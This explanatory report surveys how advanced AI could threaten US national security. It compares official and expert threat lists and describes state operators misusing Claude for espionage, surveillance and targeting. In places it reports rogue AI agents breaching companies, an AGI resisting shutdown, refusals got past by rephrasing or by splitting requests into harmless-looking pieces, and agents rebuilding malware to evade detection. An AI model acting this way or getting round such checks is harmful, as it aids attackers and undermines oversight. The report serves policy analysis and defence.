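# How Advanced AI Could Threaten US National Security: The Main Categories and How They Are Ranked

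## What makes an AI capability a national security threat

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could threaten US national security by helping hostile states and groups do harm, by driving rival states into a dangerous competition, or by causing damage that nobody ordered. Analysts in government, think tanks and AI companies usually sort these dangers into overlapping categories: enemy intelligence and command systems, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, weapons of mass destruction, propaganda, sabotage by non-state groups, arms racing, and AI systems that do harm without being directed to. "Capability", "threat" and "risk" have different meanings, and the distinctions mostly predate AI, but writers on the subject often use the terms interchangeably.

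### Capability, threat and risk

The US Department of Homeland Security's glossary of risk terms defines a capability as the "means to accomplish a mission, function, or objective" (DHS, 2010). An AI model that finds flaws in software has a capability in this sense, whether its user wants to exploit the flaws or fix them. In the DHS scheme, a threat has both the capability and the intent to do harm, while an adversary may have only the intent.

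Practitioners often add opportunity. A writer in the trade publication SecurityWeek describes a "threat triangle" of capability, opportunity and intent, which came from rules of engagement that forbade engaging anyone who did not display all three. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for US agencies, counts opportunity as part of capability and adds targeting, meaning how narrowly and persistently an adversary goes after one victim. The choice of scheme matters little, because under each one a threat is someone who wants to do harm, has the means, and can reach the target.

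Al-Qa'ida and ISIS have kept their intent to attack the United States while losing some of their capability and access. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judged that both groups still hold this intent in its Annual Threat Assessment, the agencies' yearly public report to Congress. But military operations in 2025 removed key leaders and operatives, and tighter border controls made it harder for the groups to enter the country. Their plotters have turned to recruiting U.S. residents online. AI mainly affects capability, so a capable assistant could make the most difference to a group with strong intent and weak means. A state that already employs skilled hackers and weapons scientists would probably gain mainly speed and volume.

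The Federal Emergency Management Agency teaches the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) definition of risk as the potential for an unwanted outcome, as determined by its likelihood and consequences. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths has the same expected toll as the certain loss of 100 lives, but few governments would treat them alike, which is one reason threat rankings disagree. Likelihood is harder to estimate for attacks than for floods because attackers adapt. DHS warns that estimates of what terrorism risk would be without countermeasures are poor approximations because they leave out how an intelligent adversary would respond.

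### How AI enters

The most familiar case is an adversary using AI as a tool. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator whose methods and targets matched Russian state espionage. The operator used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in a campaign against Ukrainian and other European governments, drone manufacturers, and people connected to US foreign policy.

AI can also endanger the country even if nobody misuses it, by causing rivalry between states. The US government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* carries the slogan "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." A government that believes this has reason to hurry, and so does a rival government that reads it. The danger is that either may skip steps or make misjudgments in its haste.

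AI systems can also do harm that no one directed. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that rogue AI agents had breached companies weeks before the White House settled a voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026. The threat triangle fits such cases badly, because there may be no person who intended the harm. DHS has a separate term, accidental hazard, for harm that comes from negligence, error or unintended failure. Yet the department's general definition of a threat, which FEMA reproduces, includes any entity or action with the potential to harm life, information or property. A runaway AI system plainly meets that definition, but it is not clearly a threat if a threat must have intent. Some disagreements over whether such systems belong on a list of national security threats may stem from whether the definition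 used requires intent.

### What AI adds and what it leaves in place

Uplift is how much more an actor can do with AI than with the other tools already available. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) defines it more loosely, as the help a model provides beyond what the user already knows. A model that recites a textbook gives a novice plenty of uplift under the looser definition, but it may give none when compared with a search engine and the textbook itself. Anthropic compares the harm done with AI to the harm done without it, in terms of speed, scale and depth. In one of its cases, a criminal took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. Measuring uplift from that pace would require a comparable theft done without AI.

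A bottleneck is a step that AI does not remove and that limits the whole effort. A model may explain how to make a toxic chemical, but the user still has to obtain the ingredients and handle them without dying or attracting notice, so a large uplift at one step can change the outcome very little.

Much of the relevant knowledge is dual use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful uses. Chemistry is the standard example, since the same laboratory procedure can yield a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale AI and a US government partner built a test of 600 questions about such knowledge and ran roughly 30 frontier models on it. According to FedScoop, the models were right about half the time, and the best model about 67% of the time. Models that identified a question as potentially dual use still answered it in most cases. Scale's researchers had expected refusals to rise with the risk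 and fall with the benefit, but found no such pattern. Refusing every question that could serve a harmful purpose would not solve the problem, because it would also deny answers to chemists doing legitimate work.

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, whereas a simple chatbot only answers. The Russian operator's agents checked whether security products had detected the operator's malware, and if so, they rewrote and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Defenders used to slow spies down by publishing ways to recognise their tools, which forced the spies to make new ones. The agents shortened that delay, at least for this operator.

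Agents matter because harm usually takes many steps. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, in battle or in a computer network. DHS uses a similar idea for terrorism, the attack path, which can include recruitment, training, surveillance, funding, and the attack itself. The Russian operator used AI for reconnaissance, getting in, keeping access, and collecting and removing data, which are all steps in a network intrusion. Anthropic argues that AI working along the whole chain is a greater danger than AI developing new exploits (ways of using a software flaw to break in), which commentators have concentrated on.

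### Frontier and open-weight models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The strongest have been closed, so people can use them only through the developer, which can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. An open-weight model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and alter. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models whose developers also release the training data and code.

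Releasing a model's weights has benefits, including privacy, low cost and independent safety research, but it is irreversible. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines that nobody monitors. Refusals did little to hinder AISI's own tests. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but testers got past this by asking again a few times.

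As of December 2026, AI models can do much of an intruder's work. In most of the cyber operations Anthropic described, which ran from December 2025 to August 2026, AI carried out or coordinated the attack while people chose the targets and reviewed the results. One intruder used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Apart from one case of illicit distillation (training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities), none of the misuse involved Anthropic's strongest model classes, Fable and Mythos, so these cases understate what the most capable models can do. AISI, which has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023, saw some of the largest jumps in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and stronger models have come out since.

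Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from three to ten months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of the leading open models on December 3 and counted the days since a public closed model first reached them. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. On a different index, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. For cyber abilities alone, AISI estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for models released through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones. Models may do better on public tests because they were in effect trained on them, so the smallest estimates may be too low. Raschka also points out that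 laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The lag gives defenders a few months to prepare using the best closed models before similar abilities circulate without the same safeguards.

### Four questions to ask of any category

Four questions bring these concepts to bear on a particular threat. The Russian espionage case shows how they work.

- Who would act? A Russian-speaking operator with the intent of a state spy. Some of the opportunity came through hotel Wi-Fi: the operator broke into the companies that run it and redirected guests' traffic.
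- What does AI add at each step? It built target lists, set up the phishing (the fraudulent messages and sign-in pages that trick people into giving access), repaired detected malware, and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.
- Which bottleneck remains? People still chose the targets and adjusted the instructions that steered the agents. The main way in also depended on a victim completing a sign-in.
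- What evidence exists? Observed use, as reported by the company whose model the operator abused.

Evidence comes from observed use, controlled tests and forecasts, and each has a weakness. Observed use proves that something happens, but not how often. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and novel, and a company can monitor only its own service, so it has no record of attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers.

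Controlled tests allow fair comparison between models. One of AISI's cyber ranges (simulated networks for testing attackers) requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which the institute estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. In the mid-2026 tests, the ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A good score shows capability under those conditions, but does not measure whether anyone has the intent or opportunity to attack.

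Forecasts range from expert judgement to simulation games. The Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, a programme at the think tank RAND, has run hundreds of these games with policymakers and industry leaders. The games can show how officials might respond to a crisis, but not whether the crisis will happen.

### Who judges the threats

The intelligence agencies give the government's official view of who wants to harm the country and how. Their Annual Threat Assessment, which Congress requires, mainly looks one year ahead, so it may give too little space to dangers that develop more slowly.

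The government began judging the models themselves more recently, and it has just changed how it does so. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House executive order of June 2, directs the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of cyber abilities. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order creates no power to license models. Because the threshold covers only hacking, a model that was dangerous only in biology would not meet it.

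Outsiders can check little of this. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that by September the White House had not published the testing framework it finished in August. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that no outsider is in a position to catch errors. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, which have secure facilities and no stake in the result, assess the models first. This would take more time and money but leave the final decision with the government.

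The civilian testing body, originally the AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name is in line with an order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, as reported in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had earlier made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements left out some frontier companies and did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

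CAISSI is small and currently unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report to it informally. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. Critics fear that politics will bias the centre's findings, while others think it may gain influence and money from being closer to the president.

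That leaves much of the public evidence to outside evaluators and the AI companies. Evaluators such as AISI and Scale AI can run the same test on many firms' models, though AISI answers to the British government and Scale sells testing. The companies see what users actually attempt, which no outside test can reproduce, but they have products to sell and decide which cases to publish.

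## How official and expert lists divide the threats

Intelligence agencies, think tanks, AI companies and state legislatures have all listed the dangers of advanced AI, and no two lists have the same headings. Much of the difference comes from what each list is for. Intelligence agencies have to tell Congress which adversaries to watch, companies have to decide which customers to ban, and legislators need a definition that a court could apply. A danger may be missing from a list because its writers thought it unlikely or because dealing with it was not their job.

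### Two early lists

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues, divided threats by what an attacker would target. Digital security covered hacking, physical security drones and other machines, and political security propaganda and surveillance. The report considered only deliberate misuse and left out races in which rivals cut corners on safety, as well as conflicts that escalate because autonomous weapons act too fast for people to intervene.

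The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, named five emerging threats in its 2021 final report: information operations, the harvesting of data on individuals, faster cyberattacks, attacks on AI systems themselves, and AI-enabled biotechnology. It discussed autonomous weapons in a separate chapter. Both early lists gave propaganda a prominent place, but the government's main threat report later dropped it.

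### The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment

The intelligence agencies released their latest assessment on March 18, 2026. *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) lists its three broad parts: the homeland, technological challenges, and "diverse threat vectors". The last covers military, space and cyber threats and weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical), followed by a review of each world region. The agencies therefore sort some threats by where the harm would fall, some by technology and some by country. AI has its own heading under technological challenges, next to quantum computing, and takes up about one of the 34 pages.

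On that page, the U.S. Intelligence Community says that armed forces have used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions, which it considers a significant change in modern warfare. It also expects that AI could help design weapons, affect cyber attack and defence, and give uncrewed vehicles more autonomy. Intelligence analysts can use it to make sense of very large datasets. Any country, including the United States, could use AI in these ways, and the agencies do not say which adversary is furthest ahead in each.

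China is the only rival the AI page singles out. The agencies call it the most capable competitor and judge that it aims to displace the United States as the world's AI leader by 2030, using its large talent pool, extensive data, government funding and foreign partnerships. Their main concern here is that the United States could lose its lead. They write that this lead brings a first-mover advantage and that other powers' progress is challenging it.

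The agencies treat competition in space differently in the same document. They warn that better American satellites will create a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make others less safe, leading those states to arm in response. The agencies expect competitors to respond with new weapons and more aggressive strategies. They do not apply this reasoning to AI, although an American lead in military AI could alarm a rival in much the same way.

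The agencies also call it "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines", and say that engineers must reduce the risks of AI autonomy before anyone deploys these applications widely. They do not describe how control might fail or what damage would follow. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, was blunter when she presented the assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee, speaking of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people" (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). Neither she nor the agencies specified whether the concern is a faulty weapon, a runaway agent or something else.

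The cyber and WMD sections do not mention AI, though a reader might expect them to. The cyber section covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups, which extort money by locking or stealing data. The agencies report that ransomware groups are moving to faster attacks in greater volume, but they do not mention AI as a cause. The WMD section lists synthetic biology, genomic editing and other technologies that could lead to new biological threats, but not AI.

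Gabbard partly filled the gap in her spoken remarks by saying that AI would probably accelerate cyber threats. She gave the example of an August 2025 data extortion operation whose targets included government, health care and emergency services organisations. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes the operation as run from China, but Gabbard's published statement does not attribute it to any country.

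Two analysts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, found the assessment too cautious about hacking in general. In *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, Montgomery and Yang (2026) approve of the assessment's treatment of AI and quantum computing as force multipliers, meaning tools that make an adversary's existing operations more effective, but say the agencies hedged on specific cyber operations already under way.

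The one-year horizon only partly explains the brevity, because the U.S. Intelligence Community looks well beyond a year for missiles. It projects that the number able to threaten the homeland will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. It offers no comparable projection for AI, only China's ambitions for 2030 and a general statement that AI's impact will grow. Missiles are easier to forecast, since analysts can count silos and flight tests. The agencies also stopped taking in new information on March 14, 2026, so the document predates the jump in models' hacking abilities that British government testers measured in April.

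### What changed since 2024

The 2024 edition covered hostile states first and then problems that cross borders, and AI appeared in both halves. Under the heading "Disruptive Technology", the U.S. Intelligence Community warned of unintended consequences of AI, including deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video), misinformation, AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons. It reported that Russia was developing deepfakes that could fool experts and that the Chinese military was researching AI for missile guidance, target identification and autonomous systems. In a separate passage, it predicted that governments would use generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, to repress critics living abroad.

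In that edition, the agencies thought that China might try to influence the 2024 US elections at some level and that Russia probably would. They said that China was experimenting with generative AI in its influence work, and that Russia's operatives might use the technology to reach Western audiences more effectively.

In 2025 the U.S. Intelligence Community reorganised its assessment by perpetrator, so AI no longer had its own heading and appeared mainly under China and Russia. It judged that the Chinese military probably planned to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to create fake news, imitate people and enable attack networks. It also reported that pro-China accounts had used AI-generated news anchors in 2024 to inflame American arguments over drugs, immigration and abortion. Russia was using AI in deepfakes and anti-drone equipment. The sections on criminals and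 terrorists did not mention AI. Sorting by perpetrator makes it easy to see what China is doing, but harder to notice that many kinds of actor are adopting the same tool.

In 2025, the agencies also thought that Moscow probably saw value in trying to influence American elections even if the results did not change, because doubts about the electoral system served one of its core aims. The 2026 edition left out foreign threats to US elections for the first time in nearly a decade, according to Defense One's *DNI's threat assessment omits foreign election interference* (2026). It still lists disinformation among Russia's tools for pressure short of war and describes terrorist propaganda at some length, but connects neither to AI.

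Senator Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Gabbard whether this meant there was no foreign threat to the 2026 midterms. She answered that the assessment "matches the prioritization of threats", The Record reported, and said the agencies remained focused on any intelligence about such a threat. She had said in her opening statement that the agencies followed the structure of the president's National Security Strategy, so the priorities she meant were the president's. The omission is therefore weak evidence that foreign governments stopped interfering, and the agencies published no finding that would have overturned their judgement of a year earlier.

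Defense One observes that the 2026 edition treats AI far more prominently than earlier editions did, and as a force that shapes other threats rather than a separate threat. AI does receive more space and status, but the 2024 edition was more specific about the harm it might do, naming viruses, chemical weapons, deepfakes and repression. The next assessment will probably come from a new director, Jay Clayton. President Trump has also put Clayton in charge of a federal AI task force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026).

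### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND wrote a list in early 2025 that starts from the technology and asks how it could upset national security. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean AI with human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide range of mental tasks. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, set out the list for a Senate subcommittee:

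- **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive capability. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so effective that the victim's own cyber forces could not strike back.
- **Systemic shifts.** AGI might change the balance of power more gradually, for instance by favouring large numbers of weapons over precise ones, or forces that hide over forces that search.
- **Empowered nonexperts.** AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that explains each step of making a dangerous weapon and puts it in context for someone without training.
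- **Artificial entities.** An AGI might gain enough autonomy to count as an actor in its own right, pursue aims its makers did not intend, and resist being turned off.
- **Instability.** The race to build AGI might itself lead to conflict, because governments could act on mistaken beliefs about what a rival has or is about to have.

Whether a government expects a wonder weapon or a systemic shift affects its policy. If a wonder weapon is coming, the country that builds it first gains the most, so speed is the priority. But Mitre points out that in past military innovations, adopting a technology well mattered more than inventing it. A government that believed this would worry less about a rival's laboratory being a few months ahead and more about whether its own armed forces could use AI.

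According to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre warned that progress on one problem could make another worse. For example, a crash programme to get a wonder weapon first would give rivals good reason to fear an attack, and perhaps to strike before the weapon was ready. Releasing powerful models to allies might help them adapt to a systemic shift, but it would also make theft or leakage more likely, which would increase the danger from nonexperts.

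Mitre offered the five problems as a rubric for judging whether the Pentagon's defence strategy had taken AGI into account, and the list is better suited to that than to tracking present threats. It has no category for propaganda, election interference or surveillance, and ordinary espionage does not fit it well either. Nearly every item describes what AGI "might" do, and some of this has dated quickly. In March 2025 an AI system breaking out onto the internet was a thought experiment, but by the summer of 2026 rogue AI agents had breached companies.

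### A company's list and a legal one

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report sorts cases by what customers were trying to do, using seven categories: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud and scams, misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation. Those responsible for the cases included suspected state groups, criminals, spyware sellers, state propaganda institutions, and individuals with political motives. One operation used a network of fake dating apps to defraud people, while others built systems to identify and monitor dissidents.

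This list includes influence operations, which the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment dropped, and it is based on observed behaviour, whereas Mitre's is based on forecasts. Its limits come from its purpose. It omits arms races between governments because a company cannot ban those as it can ban a propagandist. It also omits harm that an AI system does without direction, because the report is about misuse by people. Some entries, such as fraud, are crimes that would rarely threaten the country as a whole. Another entry, distillation, injures nobody directly, though it can give a foreign competitor some of an American model's abilities.

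California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, has a more exact definition. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

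New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, used the term "critical harm" and set the casualty threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Legislators later amended the act to follow California's definition closely.

A fixed threshold lets developers know what they must plan for, but it leaves out harms that accumulate. A long propaganda campaign might seriously damage a country without any single incident killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property. The definition also excludes most current AI-assisted hacking, because it requires the model to act without human oversight and people usually choose the targets. These laws were meant to regulate developers, not to cover every threat to the nation. Many developers also set danger thresholds of their own.

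### The lists side by side

| List | How it divides the subject | What it includes | What it omits or barely mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | By what is attacked | Digital, physical and political security | Arms racing, harm without malice |
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | By kind of threat | Information operations, data harvesting, cyberattacks, attacks on AI systems, biotechnology | Autonomous weapons (in a separate chapter), AI acting undirected |
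| U.S. Intelligence Community, 2024 | By state, then by shared problem | Deepfakes, election influence, computer viruses, chemical weapons, repression, military uses | Loss of human control |
| U.S. Intelligence Community, 2025 | By perpetrator | Chinese and Russian fake media, attack networks, intelligent weapons | AI use by criminals and terrorists, loss of human control |
| U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026 | By place, technology, type of threat and region | Targeting, weapons design, cyber operations, uncrewed vehicles, Chinese competition, human control | Election interference, AI-made disinformation, AI's role in WMD |
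| Mitre, 2025 | By how AGI could upset security | Wonder weapons, systemic shifts, empowered nonexperts, artificial entities, instability | Propaganda, surveillance, ordinary espionage |
| Anthropic, 2026 | By what the customer was doing | Cyber and influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, distillation | Arms racing, undirected harm, chemical and nuclear weapons |
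| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | By size of harm and the model's part in it | WMD assistance, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, loss of control | Propaganda, surveillance, help with conventional weapons, arms racing |

Cyberattacks come closest to being on every list, though Mitre treats them as examples of larger problems. The intelligence agencies' lists did not include loss of human control until 2026, while Mitre and the legislators treat it as a separate danger. Propaganda has dropped out of the government's assessments, even though a leading AI company continues to find and report it.

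### One case under every list

A freelance Russian team might use a commercial AI model to help build a swarm of armed drones that coordinate with one another without a person steering each one. Anthropic's scheme would classify this as conventional weapons development, and Brundage and colleagues would classify it as a threat to physical security. Both classifications depend on what the team is making, regardless of who is paying.

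The case belongs in the Russia chapter of the 2025 Annual Threat Assessment if the team works for the Russian military. If the team is looking for any buyer it can find, the case belongs with the nonstate actors, but that chapter is about criminals and terrorists, and freelance engineers may be neither. The case would have fit more easily in the 2024 edition, which had a section on private military and security companies and named advanced drones as a possible result of disruptive technology. In the 2026 edition, the swarm could fall under AI, which covers the autonomy of uncrewed vehicles, or under military threats, where the agencies discuss autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

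The swarm's place in Mitre's categories depends on the team's skill and the weapon's effect. If the team could not have built the swarm without AI, its members are empowered nonexperts. If they are competent engineers who now work faster, the more important development may be a systemic shift towards large numbers of cheap weapons. The swarm would be a wonder weapon only if it gave its owner a decisive advantage, which seems unlikely for something a small team can build and others can copy.

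The case would probably not count under the California definition, because helping to design a conventional weapon is not among the listed ways of contributing, however many people the weapon might kill. It could count if the frontier model itself chose the targets and directed the drones without meaningful human oversight, since the attack might then amount to murder.

The case can also involve cyber operations, because a team that lacks a component may be able to steal it. The Russian espionage operator in Anthropic's report stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. Anthropic listed this under cyber operations, a category that describes how the operator got the technology. An analyst tracking autonomous weapons would want the theft on a different list because of what the technology could help build.

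## AI in enemy intelligence and military command

The Russian operator who stole the drone software also took far more mail and records than a few people could read. Intelligence services have long had to find the few items that matter in what they collect, work out whom those items concern, and get the result to a commander in time to act. AI now does much of the sorting and some of the locating. Software that proposes targets and plans has spread through the US military, and Chinese researchers are building their own. The United States could suffer if its rivals see more and strike sooner, or if commanders on both sides move too fast to catch a mistake.

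### Finding and locating people

Intelligence officers call the early steps of targeting "find" and "fix". Finding means identifying a person, account, vehicle or building and establishing why it matters. Fixing means tying it to a place and time. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) argues that the cost of this labour often protects people more than secrecy does. The data that would expose them is often free online, cheap to buy or already held by a hostile intelligence service, but analysts who can search it and connect the pieces are scarce.

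Anthropic reports that the Russian operator combined guest records stolen from hotels with data from the guests' devices to identify people linked to Ukraine, including officials and drone makers. The operator also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, along with registry data on over half a million companies.

To measure how well models do such work, Anthropic gave them simulated posts from WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook. The models had to identify which accounts belonged to the same person, then classify each person as a target, a useful associate or a bystander. The 200 tasks came from two fictional protest movements, in Mexico City and Kolkata. The score was F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the model's answers that are correct and R is the share of the correct answers that it finds. A model that links every account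 to every other finds all the true links but scores badly, because most of its answers are wrong.

Claude Mythos Preview did best at both jobs. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, roughly matched the leaders at linking accounts on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones, which had more irrelevant material and targets who covered their tracks better. The AI-written posts were repetitive and unnatural, so the ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the scores. This flaw casts less doubt on the difference in speed. An analyst would need two and a half hours just to read a typical task, which contained about 37,000 words, while Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes.

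For the photograph test, Anthropic took 6,000 geotagged images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, spread across the continents, hid the tags, and asked models to locate them without any search tool. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 km, meaning half its guesses were closer than that. The top 0.01% of players of GeoGuessr, a game of locating Google Street View scenes, had a median error of 151 km over a set of recorded matches. The tasks are similar, but nobody has tested the players on the same photographs. The players could move around inside the scene, while the models had a single still image, and the Flickr pictures were far more varied than views from a road.

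Much of the gain seems to come from broader world knowledge. Mythos 5 correctly placed one pub in Cape Town, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 focused on a more famous Stags Head pub in New Zealand and guessed Melbourne and Wellington.

In a third test, models read a week of posts by each of 1,697 Twitter users and estimated where the user lived. The models could search the web, but a monitor blocked searches for the posts themselves. Because the posts have been public since 2010, the testers also checked whether models could locate users from their pseudonyms alone, and none could.

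| Model | Photographs: median error | Photographs: placed within 1 km | Posts: median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |

Always guessing New York would have given a median error of 727 km on the posts. At least one model placed 135 of the users within a kilometre of home. Of those, 95 had largely revealed where they lived by naming a dormitory, a venue or a street. For another 17 who had not, the models used dialect, slang, bus and train lines, local radio and sports teams. The testers attributed the remaining 23 mostly to luck.

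An error of 20 or 37 km is small enough to place someone in the right metropolitan area. That helps an intelligence service that wants to know which of its critics live in Vancouver, but it is too imprecise for aiming a missile. The share of photographs placed within a kilometre may matter more. A person who posts a hundred pictures gives the model a hundred chances to locate them that closely, although an analyst would still have to work out which guesses were accurate. Anthropic, which also tested drone guidance software in the study, did not test whether the model could find someone in near real time on a thinly populated battlefield. It also did not measure uplift, so the tests do not show how much a trained analyst with ordinary tools would gain.

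### Surveillance with fewer analysts

Some governments already use models this way. A Chinese intelligence unit that monitors religious groups once had many teams of analysts. Anthropic reports that it is now a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The office had Claude compile files on Catholic cardinals across Asia, the leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church, and members of the Tibetan administration in exile. Each file followed a template with space for the person's scandals and anything else the state could use to pressure them.

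AI can also help intelligence operators work in languages they don't speak. A China-based operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to try to recruit informants in Syria who could report on Uyghur fighters in the new Syrian army. The operator collected conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, and Claude identified people who were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. It then drafted approaches in the local dialect and translated replies as they arrived. The operator was particularly interested in people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China, because the Chinese authorities could threaten those relatives. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

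In another case from the same report, a local Chinese state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on overseas dissidents and asked it for the meeting point, route and finish of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. The bureau also wrote a staff manual on its method, so its use of Claude was probably no longer an experiment.

Iranian and Malian operators used Claude more to write software than to analyze intelligence. One Iranian unit built a browser extension that harvested users' identities and was disguised as a prayer timetable. A linked unit analyzed 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. At the consultant's request, the part that writes a dossier on any phone number no longer requires a warrant.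 Anthropic banned the consultant, but the ban did not disable the finished system because it runs on local models inside Mali.

Refusals only partly hindered this work. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from another Iranian operator, but it refused less consistently when the operator split the same project into small, harmless-looking pieces.

### Watching American forces and weapons

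An Iran-linked operator used the same methods against the US Navy, compiling targeting handbooks on its forces in the region with Claude, entirely from open sources. The handbooks included a roster of personnel taken from captions on public military photographs, the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, scripts for searching commercial satellite images, and a list of websites that revealed ship movements. The operator also catalogued known flaws in the satellite terminals and other electronics that ships carry.

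Secrecy rules could not have prevented this, because every item was already public. But the handbooks are not enough to strike a warship at sea. A broadcast or satellite image shows where a ship was, and a warship can stop broadcasting and move. An attacker needs the ship's current position, which requires the attacker to have its own sensors within range.

A China-based team of three used Claude to study American directed-energy weapons, which damage targets with lasers or microwaves. The leader self-identified as a defence intelligence writer and the editor of an internal publication. When a vehicle-mounted microwave weapon for stopping drone swarms was publicly disclosed, the team asked about it within days. To identify one microwave-generating component and its manufacturer, the team assigned probabilities to the candidates and revised them as it learned more. It also traced who owned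 the suppliers and drafted public-records requests to a military programme office.

Anthropic judged that the aim was to copy the weapon, develop countermeasures and compare it with Chinese equivalents. The resulting briefings were for senior Communist Party, military or state security leaders. This is ordinary technical intelligence work that a well-staffed institute could have done without AI. With Claude, three people searched more than a dozen databases and produced long reports with appendices of about 45 pages. Even if they had guessed the component correctly, they would not have learned how to manufacture it.

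Another China-based operator compared a planned anti-torpedo system with named American programmes and wrote a briefing on US Navy systems from public reporting. The operator also had Claude act as a hostile expert reviewer for each draft of a technical proposal, which grew to more than 200 pages. Expert review usually takes weeks, so a developer who can rehearse it overnight may win approval sooner, though they must still persuade the real reviewers and the engineers who test the weapon.

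### What a decision-support system does

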